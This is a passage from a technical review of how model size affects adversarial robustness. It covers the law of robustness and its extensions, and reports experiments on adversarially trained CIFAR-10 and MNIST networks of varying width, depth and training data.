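That step is hard to reconcile with the latent variable model as Vilucchio and colleagues define it. When p is much larger than d, z can be recovered almost exactly from the features, so the learner has n examples of a nearly noise-free problem with d variables. Its standard error should settle at a value below 50 per cent that depends on n/d, as it does for the class average. For a large penalty and n/d = 2, the paper's coefficients give a correlation of 0.75·√(d/p). The direct calculation gives 0.75, which corresponds to the standard error of 23.1 per cent in the last row of the table. The published reversal depends on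 this doubtful step, so it shouldn't count as settled.

Consistent robust error can turn upwards simply because standard error eventually stops improving as features are added, while the classifier may still be becoming more responsive to z. For the class average at n/d = 2, this produces an upturn when ε is moderately above 1.2. At ε = 1.5, the consistent robust error falls from 69.6 per cent at p/n = 0.5 to about 69.2 per cent near p/n = 2, then rises to 69.9 per cent. The boundary error in this example rises with p at every radius.

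### The change in the abstract

The paper's abstract has changed. The June 2025 version stated that as models become more overparametrised, "their vulnerability to label-preserving perturbations grows". The revised version says that overparametrisation affects this vulnerability "in a metric- and regime-dependent manner". In May 2026 the conference's programme page still showed the older wording, which makes a simpler claim than the published paper does.

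The stated conclusion changed, although most of the evidence behind it stayed the same. The June 2025 version already reported that consistent robust error fell with size, and its closing section advised against treating overparametrisation as harmful to robustness in general. Its abstract described only the boundary error, whereas the new wording covers both measures and the disputed behaviour at extreme sizes. Vilucchio and colleagues had suggested from the start that such differences between measures might explain some of the conflicting findings on neural networks.

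### Checks on a trained network and on images

The exact formulas require Gaussian latent variables, Gaussian feature noise and a linear classifier. To test how much the results depend on the linear classifier, Vilucchio and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on features from the latent variable model. As the number of features grew, robust error and consistent boundary error again increased, while consistent robust error decreased. They again attribute the decrease to better standard accuracy, and conclude that the pattern isn't an artefact of linear models.

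This experiment kept the network at 256 hidden units and increased only the number of features. Each added feature gave the network more parameters, one weight per hidden unit, and also more information about z. The result therefore supports the claim about informative features, but it does not show what happens when a network gets wider while its inputs stay the same.

The same limit applies to the theory, even when the latent variable model represents a random features network under Gaussian equivalence, because training never changes W. A network that trains its first layer could learn features that respond mainly to the true score, which would shrink the orthogonal part of Wᵀβ that consistent attacks exploit. It could instead fit noise and enlarge that part. The formulas don't determine which happens as the network grows.

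Vilucchio and colleagues also ran checks on two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (clothing). Unlike in the Gaussian model, nobody knows the true score of a real image, so any test of consistency needs a stand-in for it. A perturbation that leaves the stand-in's score unchanged may still alter what a person would see. If the stand-in is linear, the set of consistent perturbations has only one dimension fewer than the set of all perturbations. Each image has 784 pixels, so this restricts the attacker little, though it does rule out the direction that most affects the output of a model close to the stand-in.

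## The law of robustness: why smooth interpolation needs many parameters

Each of the exact analyses concerns one kind of model. Bubeck and Sellke's "universal law of robustness" is a theorem that covers almost any model with adjustable parameters, including deep networks, and it is the strongest theoretical argument that robustness requires size. About n parameters are enough for an ordinary fit to n noisy training examples, whereas a smooth fit needs on the order of nd, where d is the input dimension.

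### The theorem and its conditions

Let the inputs have length about 1 and the labels lie between −1 and 1, with label noise of variance σ². Even the true rule then has an average squared training error of about σ². A model fits below the noise level by a margin η if its training error is at most σ² − η. Write K for the model's Lipschitz constant. Bubeck and Sellke prove that, with high probability over the training set, every model in the class that fits below the noise level by η satisfies

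K ≥ C·(η/σ)·√(nd/p),

where C is constant apart from logarithmic factors.

The theorem requires some label noise, because a smooth true rule would otherwise fit the data perfectly with few parameters. It also requires that no parameter be larger than a polynomial in n and d, and that a small change in the parameters change the output only slightly. The remaining condition, isoperimetry, concerns the inputs. It means that a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. Precisely, there is a constant c such that every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant K satisfies

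P(|f(x) − E f(x)| ≥ t) ≤ 2exp(−dt²/(2cK²)) for every t ≥ 0.

Gaussian inputs with variance 1/d in each coordinate satisfy this condition with c = 1. Inputs spread uniformly over a sphere or a suitably scaled cube also satisfy it, with other values of c. The theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions, as long as the number of components is small compared with n.

### Why few smooth functions match noise

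The proof first bounds the probability that a single function matches random labels. Suppose each label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, whatever the input, and f is a function with Lipschitz constant K chosen before seeing the data. If the mean of f is at most 0, then f can equal +1 only where it exceeds its mean by at least 1. By isoperimetry, such inputs have a probability of at most 2exp(−d/(2cK²)). If the mean is positive, the same bound applies to the value −1. With d = 784, c = 1 and K = 5, the bound is about 3 in 10 million. About half of the n examples have the label that f rarely takes, so the probability that f fits them all is at most about exp(−nd/(4cK²)).

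A model class contains many functions, and training can choose among them after seeing the labels. To count them, place a fine grid over the parameter values, with M values for each parameter. The grid has M^p points, and every model in the class is close to one of them. The chance that any of these functions fits is at most M^p·exp(−nd/(4cK²)), which is negligible unless

K ≥ √(nd/(4c·p·log M)).

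The number of parameters therefore affects the bound through the number of functions that training can choose from. Bubeck and Sellke show that, when the fit is not exact, a training error below the noise level requires the model's outputs to correlate with the label noise. For a single smooth function, this correlation is typically no larger than about K/√(nd), and the same count over the grid completes the proof.

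The bound also applies to a large network that has been compressed. If only s of its p weights are nonzero, s replaces p in the formula, apart from a factor of log p.

Bubeck and Sellke also show that the bound is nearly the best possible. On the unit sphere in high dimension, random inputs are almost always more than a distance of 1 apart. A model can therefore place a smooth bump of radius 1 around each training input, with height equal to the label, and output zero elsewhere. This model fits every label, has a Lipschitz constant that doesn't grow with d, and has n(d + 1) parameters. Projecting the inputs onto fewer dimensions before placing the bumps reduces the number of parameters but makes the bumps steeper, at the rate given by the formula.

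### Numbers for MNIST and ImageNet

The MNIST training set has n = 60,000 images with d = 784 pixels, so nd is about 47 million. Without constants and logarithms, the formula gives these values for inputs of length 1:

| Parameters p | √(nd/p) | Distance over which this slope takes the output from −1 to +1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 28 | 0.07 |
| 600,000 | 8.9 | 0.23 |
| 6 million | 2.8 | 0.71 |
| 47 million | 1 | 2 |

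The proven constants are much weaker. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* gives the lower bound (η/512)·√(nd/Q), where Q is at least 3.9p. Any function that fits both a +1 and a −1 on the unit sphere has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1, because the two values differ by 2 and the points are at most 2 apart. For p = n, the proven bound exceeds this trivial one only when d is above about a million. The theorem therefore establishes how the required Lipschitz constant scales, but it gives no bound better than the trivial one for a network for MNIST.

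In 2021 Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with experiments by Madry and colleagues, though they called the comparison "highly speculative". In those experiments, the robust test accuracy of networks trained against attacks on MNIST jumped from about 10 to 90 per cent at around 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95 per cent at 3 million. Because images occupy a much smaller region than their number of pixels suggests, Bubeck and Sellke replaced d with an effective dimension between 15 and 150. The law then requires 1 million to 10 million parameters, closer to the experiments than the roughly 60,000 needed for an ordinary fit.

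"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" estimates that a robust model for ImageNet, which has 14 million images, would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robustly trained networks at the time had between 100 million and 1 billion, so the paper suggests they may have been too small to be robust on ImageNet.

The ImageNet estimate depends almost entirely on the effective dimension. Bubeck and Sellke took it to be about 2,000, a couple of orders of magnitude below the roughly 200,000 values in an image. They also cite a measurement of about 40, which would give 560 million parameters, a size that networks had already reached. They had reason to prefer a larger number, because data confined to a small region behave as if they had more dimensions, but nobody had measured this effect for ImageNet. They also acknowledge that the law concerns training error and ℓ2 smoothness, while the experiments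 used for comparison measured test accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks.

### The two-layer conjecture

The law began as a conjecture about networks with one hidden layer. In *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020) conjectured that any such network with k hidden units that fits n random inputs on the unit sphere in d dimensions, with random labels of ±1, has a Lipschitz constant of at least a constant times √(n/k). Since the network has p ≈ kd parameters, this bound is of order √(nd/p). About n/d units are enough to fit the labels, but under the conjecture the Lipschitz constant is then at least of order √d, and keeping it bounded takes about one unit per example.

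They also conjectured that networks can achieve this trade-off. They proved it at one end, where the network has n hidden units and each unit can be made to respond only to inputs very close to one training input, as in the bump construction. At the other end, they proved a version for approximate fits and special activation functions.

Their experiments suggest that ordinary training finds smoother fits in wider networks. They trained ReLU networks on 10,000 examples with d between 10 and 5,000, and recorded the largest gradient at 1,000 random points. With k = n, the largest gradient stayed roughly constant as d grew, and with k = 10n/d, it grew like √d. Random points can miss the steepest places, so this measure may understate the Lipschitz constant. The labels were also random, so the networks had no rule to learn.

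Bubeck and colleagues proved the lower bound in special cases, such as when n is close to d. *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (2021) then proved it for networks with bounded weights, and Bubeck and Sellke's theorem applies to weights of polynomial size. The original conjecture does not limit the weights, and the grid argument fails in that case because no finite grid covers all parameter values.

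For deeper networks, some limit on the parameters' range is necessary, because the number of parameters is a poor measure of a model's flexibility if each one can hold unlimited information. Bubeck and Sellke constructed a three-layer network that has a single adjustable parameter and can fit three quarters of up to 2^d/100 random labels, with a Lipschitz constant of order at most d^(3/2). The parameter's range is so large that its value selects one function from an enormous list.

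Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved the conjectured bound up to one logarithmic factor for two-layer networks with ReLU or any other continuous piecewise-linear activation. Each ReLU unit bends the network's output along a hyperplane. Bends along different hyperplanes can't cancel, except where the hyperplanes cross, so a function with Lipschitz constant K can't contain a bend sharper than 2K. The function therefore has a description with bounded coefficients, however large the original weights are, and the proof works by counting these descriptions instead of the weights. The bound also holds with the number of distinct bends in place of the number of hidden units, so redundant units don't weaken it. Whether the logarithm is necessary remains open, as does most of the conjecture for smooth activations.

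### Models that stay steep and models that reach the bound

A lower bound doesn't determine how steep a trained model is. In *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) studied the steepness of two models trained by gradient descent on unaltered data. They measured sensitivity, which is the length of the gradient at a test input multiplied by the length of that input. Sensitivity approximates how much the output changes when an attacker moves the input by a distance equal to its own length, so a robust model's sensitivity shouldn't grow with d or n.

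For random features with noisy labels, the sensitivity is provably at least of order n^(1/6), however many hidden units the network has. The theorem assumes that there are many more hidden units than examples or input dimensions, that n is below the order of d^(3/2), and that the activation function's average slope is not zero. When p exceeds nd, the universal law allows a bounded sensitivity, but random features don't achieve it.

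When n is proportional to d, the proof gives a stronger bound of order √d. This agrees with the exact results for minimum-norm random features fits, whose sensitivity levelled off at about 0.95·√d. But the adversarial risk of the same fits fell as the network grew. The true rule in that example, x·β₀ with β₀ of length 1, has a sensitivity of √d, so any model that learns the rule well is non-robust by this measure.

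Bombari and colleagues study the neural tangent kernel (NTK) model with an even activation function, one that takes the same value at t and −t. They prove that the sensitivity is at most of order √(nd/p), up to a logarithm, when the number of hidden units is at least of order n. This matches the universal lower bound. It confirms the conjecture that two-layer networks can achieve the trade-off, although for sensitivity at a typical test input instead of the Lipschitz constant. The proof assumes that the number of hidden units grows no faster than d.

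The even activation limits what the model can learn. In this NTK model, each hidden unit contributes a linear function of x multiplied by the slope of the activation. Both factors change sign when x does, so the model always makes the same prediction at x and −x. It therefore cannot represent any part of a linear rule, and when it is trained on one with Gaussian inputs, its standard risk is never below the zero predictor's. The model is robust in this setting, but it could learn nothing from the data used in the exact regression analyses.

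The experiments show the same difference between activations. In random features models with d = 1,000, sensitivity levelled off as width grew for tanh, which has a linear part, but kept falling for the even activation x². Tanh was also more sensitive than x² on two-class subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). In the NTK model on artificial data, the sensitivity for tanh levelled off at about ten times that for x².

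### Other inputs and other losses

Real data may not satisfy isoperimetry. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) proved a lower bound of order √(n/p) for any input distribution on the unit ball. They suggest that p of order n may be enough for smooth interpolation on general data. They also note that a model with about a million parameters can robustly fit the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10.

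However, a weaker lower bound doesn't show that fewer parameters are enough, and the stronger bound still applies to Gaussian inputs. We can't use the CIFAR-10 example to choose between the two bounds, because an effective dimension of 20 would make nd exactly a million.

Wu and colleagues also proved that the Lipschitz constant is at least of order n^(1/d) for a model of any size, so adding parameters can't remove this limit. With enough examples, some pairs of training inputs with different noise are so close together that no smooth function can fit both. The limit matters only for data of low dimension. For n = 60,000, n^(1/d) is 3.0 at d = 10 but only 1.01 at d = 784.

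*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* extends the theorem to inputs with heavier tails than Gaussian inputs, such as those with independent Laplace coordinates, whose tails are exponential. Smooth functions of these inputs still concentrate around their mean, but large deviations are more common than in the Gaussian case. The bound √(nd/p) still holds with the same constant as long as p, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, is at most 61n. For much larger models, the guarantee weakens to order √d·n/p, and a construction with Laplace inputs shows that this loss does occur when p/n is extremely large.

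Under the weaker guarantee, a bounded Lipschitz constant requires p of order n√d instead of nd. For a dataset the size of MNIST, that is about 1.7 million parameters instead of 47 million. The number of parameters the law requires therefore depends on the tails of the data as well as on their dimension.

Other extensions change the loss or the type of output. Bubeck and Sellke's argument also covers bounded Lipschitz losses. Das and colleagues extended the law in 2025 to Bregman losses, which include common classification losses. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) treats classifiers, whose outputs jump at the decision boundary and so have no finite Lipschitz constant. It analyses the score that determines the class instead, and shows that a classifier with low training error needs on the order of nd parameters to have both a smooth score and high average confidence.

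### What a smooth model can predict

All these results limit how smooth an overfitted model can be. They would conflict with the exact analyses only if this kind of smoothness implied low adversarial risk, and isoperimetry shows that it often doesn't.

The definition of isoperimetry implies that the predictions of a model with Lipschitz constant K have a standard deviation of at most 2K·√(c/d) on fresh inputs. With K = 1, c = 1 and d = 784, this is 0.07. If the labels are +1 and −1 in equal numbers, such a model's standard risk is at least 0.86, compared with 1 for the zero predictor. In the extreme case of the bump construction, the model fits every training label but predicts zero on almost all fresh inputs, because they miss the bumps. The very smooth fits that require nd parameters therefore predict little better than the zero predictor on inputs from a single isoperimetric distribution.

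A useful model must have a larger Lipschitz constant. For a linear rule whose output has variance 1, the constant is √d when inputs are scaled to length 1. Setting K = √d in the law gives p of order n rather than nd. The exact regression analyses concern models of this kind and keep p/n constant as d grows, so none of their models has nd parameters. In this range, the law requires only that p/n not be too small for a model that fits the noise, so adversarial risk can still rise with p/n.

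If the inputs form well-separated clusters, however, a smooth function can also be accurate, because it can be nearly constant within each cluster and take different values on different clusters. It therefore matters that the theorem allows mixtures. If each class of images forms such a cluster and a few labels are wrong, a model needs about nd parameters to fit the wrong labels smoothly, and it can still classify well. The clusters in the Gaussian mixture used for the exact classification results are not well separated, because their centres are a distance of 2 apart while the inputs have length about √d.

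### Whether to fit the noise at all

The law applies only to models that fit the training data below the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level would avoid the need for a large model. Hassani and Javanmard point out that an underparametrised model may leave some training error and still have a small Lipschitz constant.

Bubeck and Sellke also present the theorem in reverse, as a generalisation bound. If p is far below nd/K², every model in the class with a Lipschitz constant of at most K has nearly the same loss on the training set as on fresh data. A small, smooth model therefore can't overfit much, and it needs more parameters to memorise noise smoothly. Memorising noise also hurts performance under attack, as Peng and Yang proved for every interpolator when training inputs lie within the attacker's reach.

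More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect the law to adversarial test error. A model with Lipschitz constant K and training error T has an adversarial training error of at most (√T + Kε)², because an attack of radius ε can change its output by at most Kε. Its adversarial test error is at least σ², the variance of the noise in the test labels. For an exact fit with K = 1, ε = 0.1 and σ² = 0.25, the adversarial error is at most 0.01 on the training set and at least 0.25 on fresh data. A low adversarial training error in such a model is therefore no evidence of a low adversarial test error. The gap doesn't prove that the smooth fit is bad, however, because the true rule also has a test error of at least σ².

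The Lipschitz constant can also overstate a model's vulnerability to adversarial perturbations, because it depends only on where the model is steepest. Bubeck and Sellke note that a model can interpolate with an exponentially small average squared gradient, so no similar law holds for average steepness.

More parameters can still help a model that does fit noisy labels exactly. Suppose a model has learned the true rule and adds a bump at each training input to absorb that example's noise. An attacker can exploit the noise only by reaching a bump. If the bumps depend on a projection of the inputs onto p/n dimensions, the attacker must move an input of length 1 by a distance of order √(p/(nd)) to reach one. This distance grows with p and becomes comparable to the input's length when p is of order nd.

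The law of robustness doesn't imply that training finds a smooth interpolating fit. For example, as a random features network grows, adversarial training without a penalty approaches the zero predictor.

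## Trained neural networks of different sizes

Exact formulas for adversarial test error exist only for models far simpler than the deep networks in use, so researchers have to measure how size affects those networks. Most use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes. The standard attack is an ℓ∞ attack of radius 8/255, which can shift every colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Papers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack, which equals 100 per cent minus the robust error. A network that gives every image the same label has a robust accuracy of 10 per cent.

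No formula gives the worst perturbation for a deep network, so experimenters search for it. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the image a small step in the direction that increases the loss and projects it back into the attack ball whenever it leaves. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used PGD both to test networks and to train them, and most later studies do the same.

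### Networks too small to learn under attack

On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues started with a network that had 2 and 4 filters in its two convolutional layers and 64 hidden units, then repeatedly doubled its size. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Small networks could learn to classify unaltered digits, but after training against PGD they gave every digit the same label. Larger networks did learn, and their adversarial training loss fell as they grew. They suggest that adversarial training needs larger networks because it has to separate the boxes of permitted perturbations around the data points, not just the points themselves, which can take a much more complicated boundary.

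The smallest network has at most about 14,000 parameters for 60,000 training images, so it is underparametrised. Its constant label corresponds to the zero predictor in the linear examples. Predicting zero was the best option in some of those examples, but a better rule exists on MNIST, where a larger network kept an accuracy of 89.3 per cent under the strongest attack in the study. Size can therefore help simply by allowing the network to represent a robust rule. Linear models with a linear true rule do not capture this benefit.

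On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared a residual network with a version ten times as wide. The wide version correctly classified 87.3 per cent of unaltered test images and 45.8 per cent under a 20-step PGD attack.

### How a failed attack makes a network look robust

A search that finds no harmful perturbation doesn't prove that none exists, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value. The same wide network had a robust accuracy of 56.1 per cent against a single gradient step, 50.0 per cent against 7 steps and 45.8 per cent against the 20-step attack.

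More PGD steps do not help if the gradient is uninformative, a problem called gradient masking. When the loss is almost flat at the image itself but rises steeply a short distance away, PGD hardly moves, and the image counts as safe. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) reports an extreme case in a network with 267 million parameters, trained with MART, a variant of adversarial training. The network's robust accuracy was 71.1 per cent against 20 PGD steps and 60.6 per cent against a stronger set of attacks.

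A weak attack can also reverse a ranking. Gowal and colleagues compared two losses for generating the attacks used in training. The margin loss gave higher robust accuracy than the usual cross-entropy loss against 40 PGD steps (54.7 versus 53.9 per cent), but lower robust accuracy against stronger attacks (48.8 versus 50.8 per cent). Many reported differences between network sizes are only one to three percentage points, so an attack that failed more often on large networks could produce them by itself. For this reason, many studies now use AutoAttack, a set of four attacks including a random search that needs no gradients.

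The dispute over size has partly been about which attack to use. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) argued that more capacity brings no real robustness. In its experiments, widening a network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers improved resistance to attacks transferred from other networks, but not to the Carlini–Wagner attack, which solves a separate optimisation problem for each image.

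Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, suspected that failed attacks explained why studies disagreed. They trained networks of ten sizes on unaltered images, from underparametrised to overparametrised, and attacked them with PGD and AutoAttack. They also ran automatic checks for the known ways a gradient attack can fail, and found no failures. The larger networks were still more robust. Failed attacks may therefore explain some of the conflicting findings, but not why larger networks were more robust in these experiments. The result agrees with the random features theory for ordinary training, where adversarial risk also falls as an overparametrised network grows.

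Even an attack that works gets stronger with more computing time. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) therefore cautions that comparing a few model sizes at one level of attack compute supports only limited conclusions. This caution also applies to image models, although attacks on language models usually add or replace words and have no counterpart to the radius ε.

### Longer training and larger networks

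Longer training and additional parameters both let a network fit its training set more closely, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that they have opposite effects on robust error. They trained a Wide ResNet, a residual network with extra filters in each layer, against PGD on CIFAR-10. The network, WRN-28-10, had 28 layers and a width factor of 10. Its robust error reached a low of 43.2 per cent soon after epoch 100, when the learning rate first dropped, and then rose to 51.4 per cent by the end of training. Error on unaltered images fell slightly over the same period, from 13.9 to 13.4 per cent, so monitoring that error alone would not have revealed the rise in robust error.

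The size of the effect varied with the attack and the data. On CIFAR-10, the robust error rose by only 2.7 percentage points under an ℓ2 attack of radius 0.5, which allows much smaller changes to the image in Euclidean distance than the ℓ∞ attack. On ImageNet, further training of a publicly released network raised its robust error from 62.7 to 85.5 per cent under an ℓ∞ attack of radius 4/255.

Rice and colleagues then varied the width factor. As width grew, robust error at the end of training followed a double descent curve, while the lowest robust error reached during training kept falling. At every width, the final network had clearly higher robust error than the best checkpoint. These results separate the effect of the number of parameters from that of fitting the training data more closely, as the ridge experiments did for linear models. In these networks, only the closer fit caused a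 lasting increase in robust error.

These results differ from the linear theory in two ways. The networks show double descent even though they minimise a decreasing loss, which produced no double descent in linear classifiers. Also, a ridge penalty and early stopping have similar effects in linear regression, but early stopping worked better for a smaller network, ResNet-18. Rice and colleagues got a robust error of 46.9 per cent by using 1,000 held-out images to decide when to stop, compared with 55.2 per cent when they trained to the end with the best ridge penalty on the weights (weight decay).

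### Width, depth and additional images

Gowal and colleagues varied width and depth together, and trained networks on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images alone or with 500,000 additional photographs that a classifier had selected and labelled. They kept the checkpoint that did best on a validation set and tested it with their stronger set of attacks. The table gives robust accuracy for the corners of their grid, with approximate parameter counts.

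| Network | Parameters | 50,000 images | 550,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 36 million | 50.8% | 58.4% |
| WRN-46-10 | 65 million | 52.0% | 59.4% |
| WRN-28-20 | 146 million | 51.8% | 59.9% |
| WRN-46-20 | 260 million | 53.2% | 61.1% |

A sevenfold increase in parameters raises robust accuracy by 2.4 points without the additional images and 2.7 points with them. When Gowal and colleagues trained the smallest network ten times, its robust accuracy varied by only about 0.2 points, so the gain is larger than the variation between runs. The additional images add between 7 and 8 points at either size. When data are limited, adding depth uses parameters more efficiently than adding width, since going from 28 to 46 layers improves robust accuracy slightly more than doubling the width does, with fewer than half the parameters.

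With 50,000 images, accuracy on unaltered images rises by 2.4 points between the smallest and largest networks, from 84.9 to 87.2 per cent, which matches the rise in robust accuracy. The boundary error stays at 34 per cent. Larger networks are more robust here because they make fewer ordinary mistakes, much as in Vilucchio and colleagues' latent variable model. The smallest network's accuracy on unaltered images varies by more than a point between runs, so the split between ordinary and boundary error is less certain than the total rise in robust accuracy. With the additional images, boundary error falls from 32.5 to 30.9 per cent.

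The exact models predict that training at the test radius regularises too little when data are limited, and that a larger training radius helps less when there are more data. The same study gives evidence on both predictions. Raising the training radius from 8/255 to 9.6/255, while still testing at 8/255, increased the robust accuracy of WRN-28-10 from 50.8 to 51.8 per cent. With the additional images, the increase was only 0.4 points. For TRADES, a form of adversarial training with a separate robustness penalty, a larger radius did not help consistently.

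The other prediction, from Hassani and Javanmard's random features model, is that very wide networks do badly without a penalty. Gowal and colleagues normally used weight decay. Without it, the robust accuracy of WRN-28-10 fell from 50.8 to 45.7 per cent, even with early stopping. Ten times the usual weight decay gave 47.6 per cent. Removing the penalty lowered robust accuracy by about twice as much as the sevenfold increase in size raised it. They tested this at only one size, so the result doesn't show whether the penalty matters more for larger networks.

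### Wider networks need a stronger robustness penalty

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, examined a different kind of penalty, the one used in the training method TRADES. TRADES minimises the loss on unaltered images plus λ times a measure of how much an attack can change the network's output. Because wide networks take a long time to train, researchers had usually tuned λ on small networks and reused the value for large ones.

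Wu and colleagues trained 34-layer Wide ResNets with width factors of 1, 5 and 10 on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with 20 PGD steps. They also measured perturbation stability, the share of test images whose predicted class stays the same under attack. For each width, the table shows the usual λ of 6 and the λ that gave the highest robust accuracy.

| Width factor | λ | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Perturbation stability |
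|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.3% | 47.8% | 69.3% |
| 1 | 9 | 73.8% | 48.0% | 71.9% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.4% | 54.5% | 68.3% |
| 5 | 12 | 81.6% | 55.6% | 72.0% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.9% | 54.2% | 67.3% |
| 10 | 18 | 82.2% | 56.4% | 72.0% |

At λ = 6, stability falls as the network gets wider, and robust accuracy is slightly lower at width factor 10 than at 5. Tripling λ raises the robust accuracy of the widest network by more than 2 points. With the best λ for each width, stability is almost the same in all three networks, and the wider ones are more robust because they are more accurate. Researchers who held λ constant could therefore wrongly conclude that widening a network beyond a certain point lowers its robust accuracy, when the drop came from a penalty too weak for the wider network.

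The fall in stability at λ = 6 is also weaker evidence of vulnerability than it seems, because stability counts wrong predictions that the attack leaves unchanged. These make up 21.5 per cent of test images for the narrowest network and 13.1 per cent for the widest. Among the images that each network classifies correctly, the attack flips the prediction for 37 per cent with the narrowest network and 36 per cent with the widest. Wu and colleagues note that a network that always outputs the same label is perfectly stable.

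Width made correct predictions more fragile under standard adversarial training. The attack flipped 38 per cent of them at width factor 1 and 41 per cent at width factor 10. Robust accuracy still rose, from 48.0 to 50.1 per cent, and a stronger penalty raised it to 55.8 per cent for the widest network.

The small drop in robust accuracy between width factors 5 and 10 depends on the attack. Wu and colleagues also tested TRADES networks with three other attacks. Under each, the widest network was half a point to one point more robust than the middle one, even at λ = 6. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, robust accuracy rose from 45.0 per cent at width factor 1 to 54.0 per cent at 10. The 2019 claim that capacity brings no robustness against this attack therefore doesn't hold for these adversarially trained networks.

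### Initial weights and random perturbations

To explain why wide networks are less stable, Wu and colleagues proved that the gradient of the loss is at most of order √k for a network with k units per layer whose weights stay close to their initial values. This upper bound does not imply that the gradient grows with width, but they also measured larger gradients in wider networks during training.

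Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, derived a tighter bound in the same regime, for the average change in the output under a random perturbation. For a network with H layers, one output and the common He initialisation, the average change divided by the radius is at most of order

√(H³k/d)·e^(−k/H³) + √(1/d).

As k grows, the bound rises, falls and then levels off. Zhu and colleagues describe this as a change from the underparametrised to the overparametrised regime. But the bound's first term peaks at k = H³/2, which depends on the depth, not on the number of training examples. The peak is therefore not an interpolation threshold, and it gives no direct information about the effect of p/n.

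Zhu and colleagues trained fully connected networks on unaltered MNIST images, with widths from 16 to 16,384 and depths from 2 to 10 layers. At every depth, the network's sensitivity to changes in the image rose with width and then fell. Deeper networks were more sensitive with He initialisation but less sensitive with LeCun initialisation, which starts from smaller weights. Under LeCun initialisation, each ReLU layer roughly halves the squared size of the signal, so the output of a deep network responds weakly to any change in the image, including changes that matter for the label. They point out that such networks are also hard to train. When the weights of a two-layer network moved far from their initial values, sensitivity fell with width over the whole range.

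If a network's output is nearly linear in the image, a random perturbation of an MNIST image changes the output by only about 3 per cent as much as the worst perturbation of the same length. For a single output, the average change is still proportional to the mean length of the gradient, so it tracks sensitivity to small ℓ2 attacks. But it ignores accuracy, so a network with a constant output gets the best possible score. These experiments help explain how width, depth and initialisation affect the gradient, but they don't measure adversarial test error.

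### Scaling laws and synthetic images

The adversarial training described so far reused the same images many times. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, generated enough synthetic images to train a network on nearly all of them just once. They trained eight Wide ResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million images, using TRADES and the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The ratio p/n therefore ranged from 0.06 to 63.

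For each level of image quality, the adversarial test loss closely followed the formula

A/p^α + B/n^β + E,

where all the constants are positive and B and E depend on the quality of the images. The formula also predicted the loss for two image generators that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit. At any n, the predicted loss falls as p grows, with no peak near p = n and no best finite size. This is strong evidence against a general curse of overparametrisation, but it comes from training in which a network has little chance to memorise individual images. Sabelli's analysis of linear models makes the same assumption of a new example at every step.

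A larger network can still be a poor choice when compute is limited, because training compute is proportional to p × n. With good synthetic images, the best p and the best n both grow roughly as the square root of compute, so the best p/n hardly changes. With the poorest synthetic images, additional data help less, and the best p grows much faster than the best n. A network with 79 million parameters reached a robust accuracy of 71.6 per cent under AutoAttack with the same training compute as the previous record holder, which had 267 million parameters and reached 70.7 per cent. According to the scaling law, the record holder's training set was too small for a network of that size.

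Bartoldson and colleagues used more compute to set a record of 73.7 per cent in 2024, with a network of 94 layers and a width factor of 16. The sizes of shallower networks of the same width suggest that it has about 365 million parameters. That makes p/n about 7,300 if n counts the 50,000 original images, or about 1.2 if n counts the 300 million distinct synthetic images in the training set.

Whether the ratio should count synthetic images depends on what it is meant to measure. They count towards memorisation, because the network would have to fit each one, but they add much less information about the true classes than real images would, because the generators learned from CIFAR-10 and pass on their errors. The effect of image quality reflects this, since no number of poor images lowers the loss to the level that good images allow. In the exact models, every new example is an independent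 draw from the true distribution, so n measures both the number of examples to fit and the amount of information about the true classes.

The fitted law implies that robust accuracy levels off near 90 per cent even with unlimited compute and perfect synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues traced much of the remaining error to the attack. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 reviewed the 2,629 attacked test images that the record network got wrong, and judged 727 of them, about 7 per cent of the whole test set, to be invalid because the image no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In some of these, the attack had produced a clear picture of something else. Robust error counts all the invalid images as mistakes, a problem that Vilucchio and colleagues' consistent attacks avoid. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.5 per cent.

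### Predictions that these networks can and cannot test

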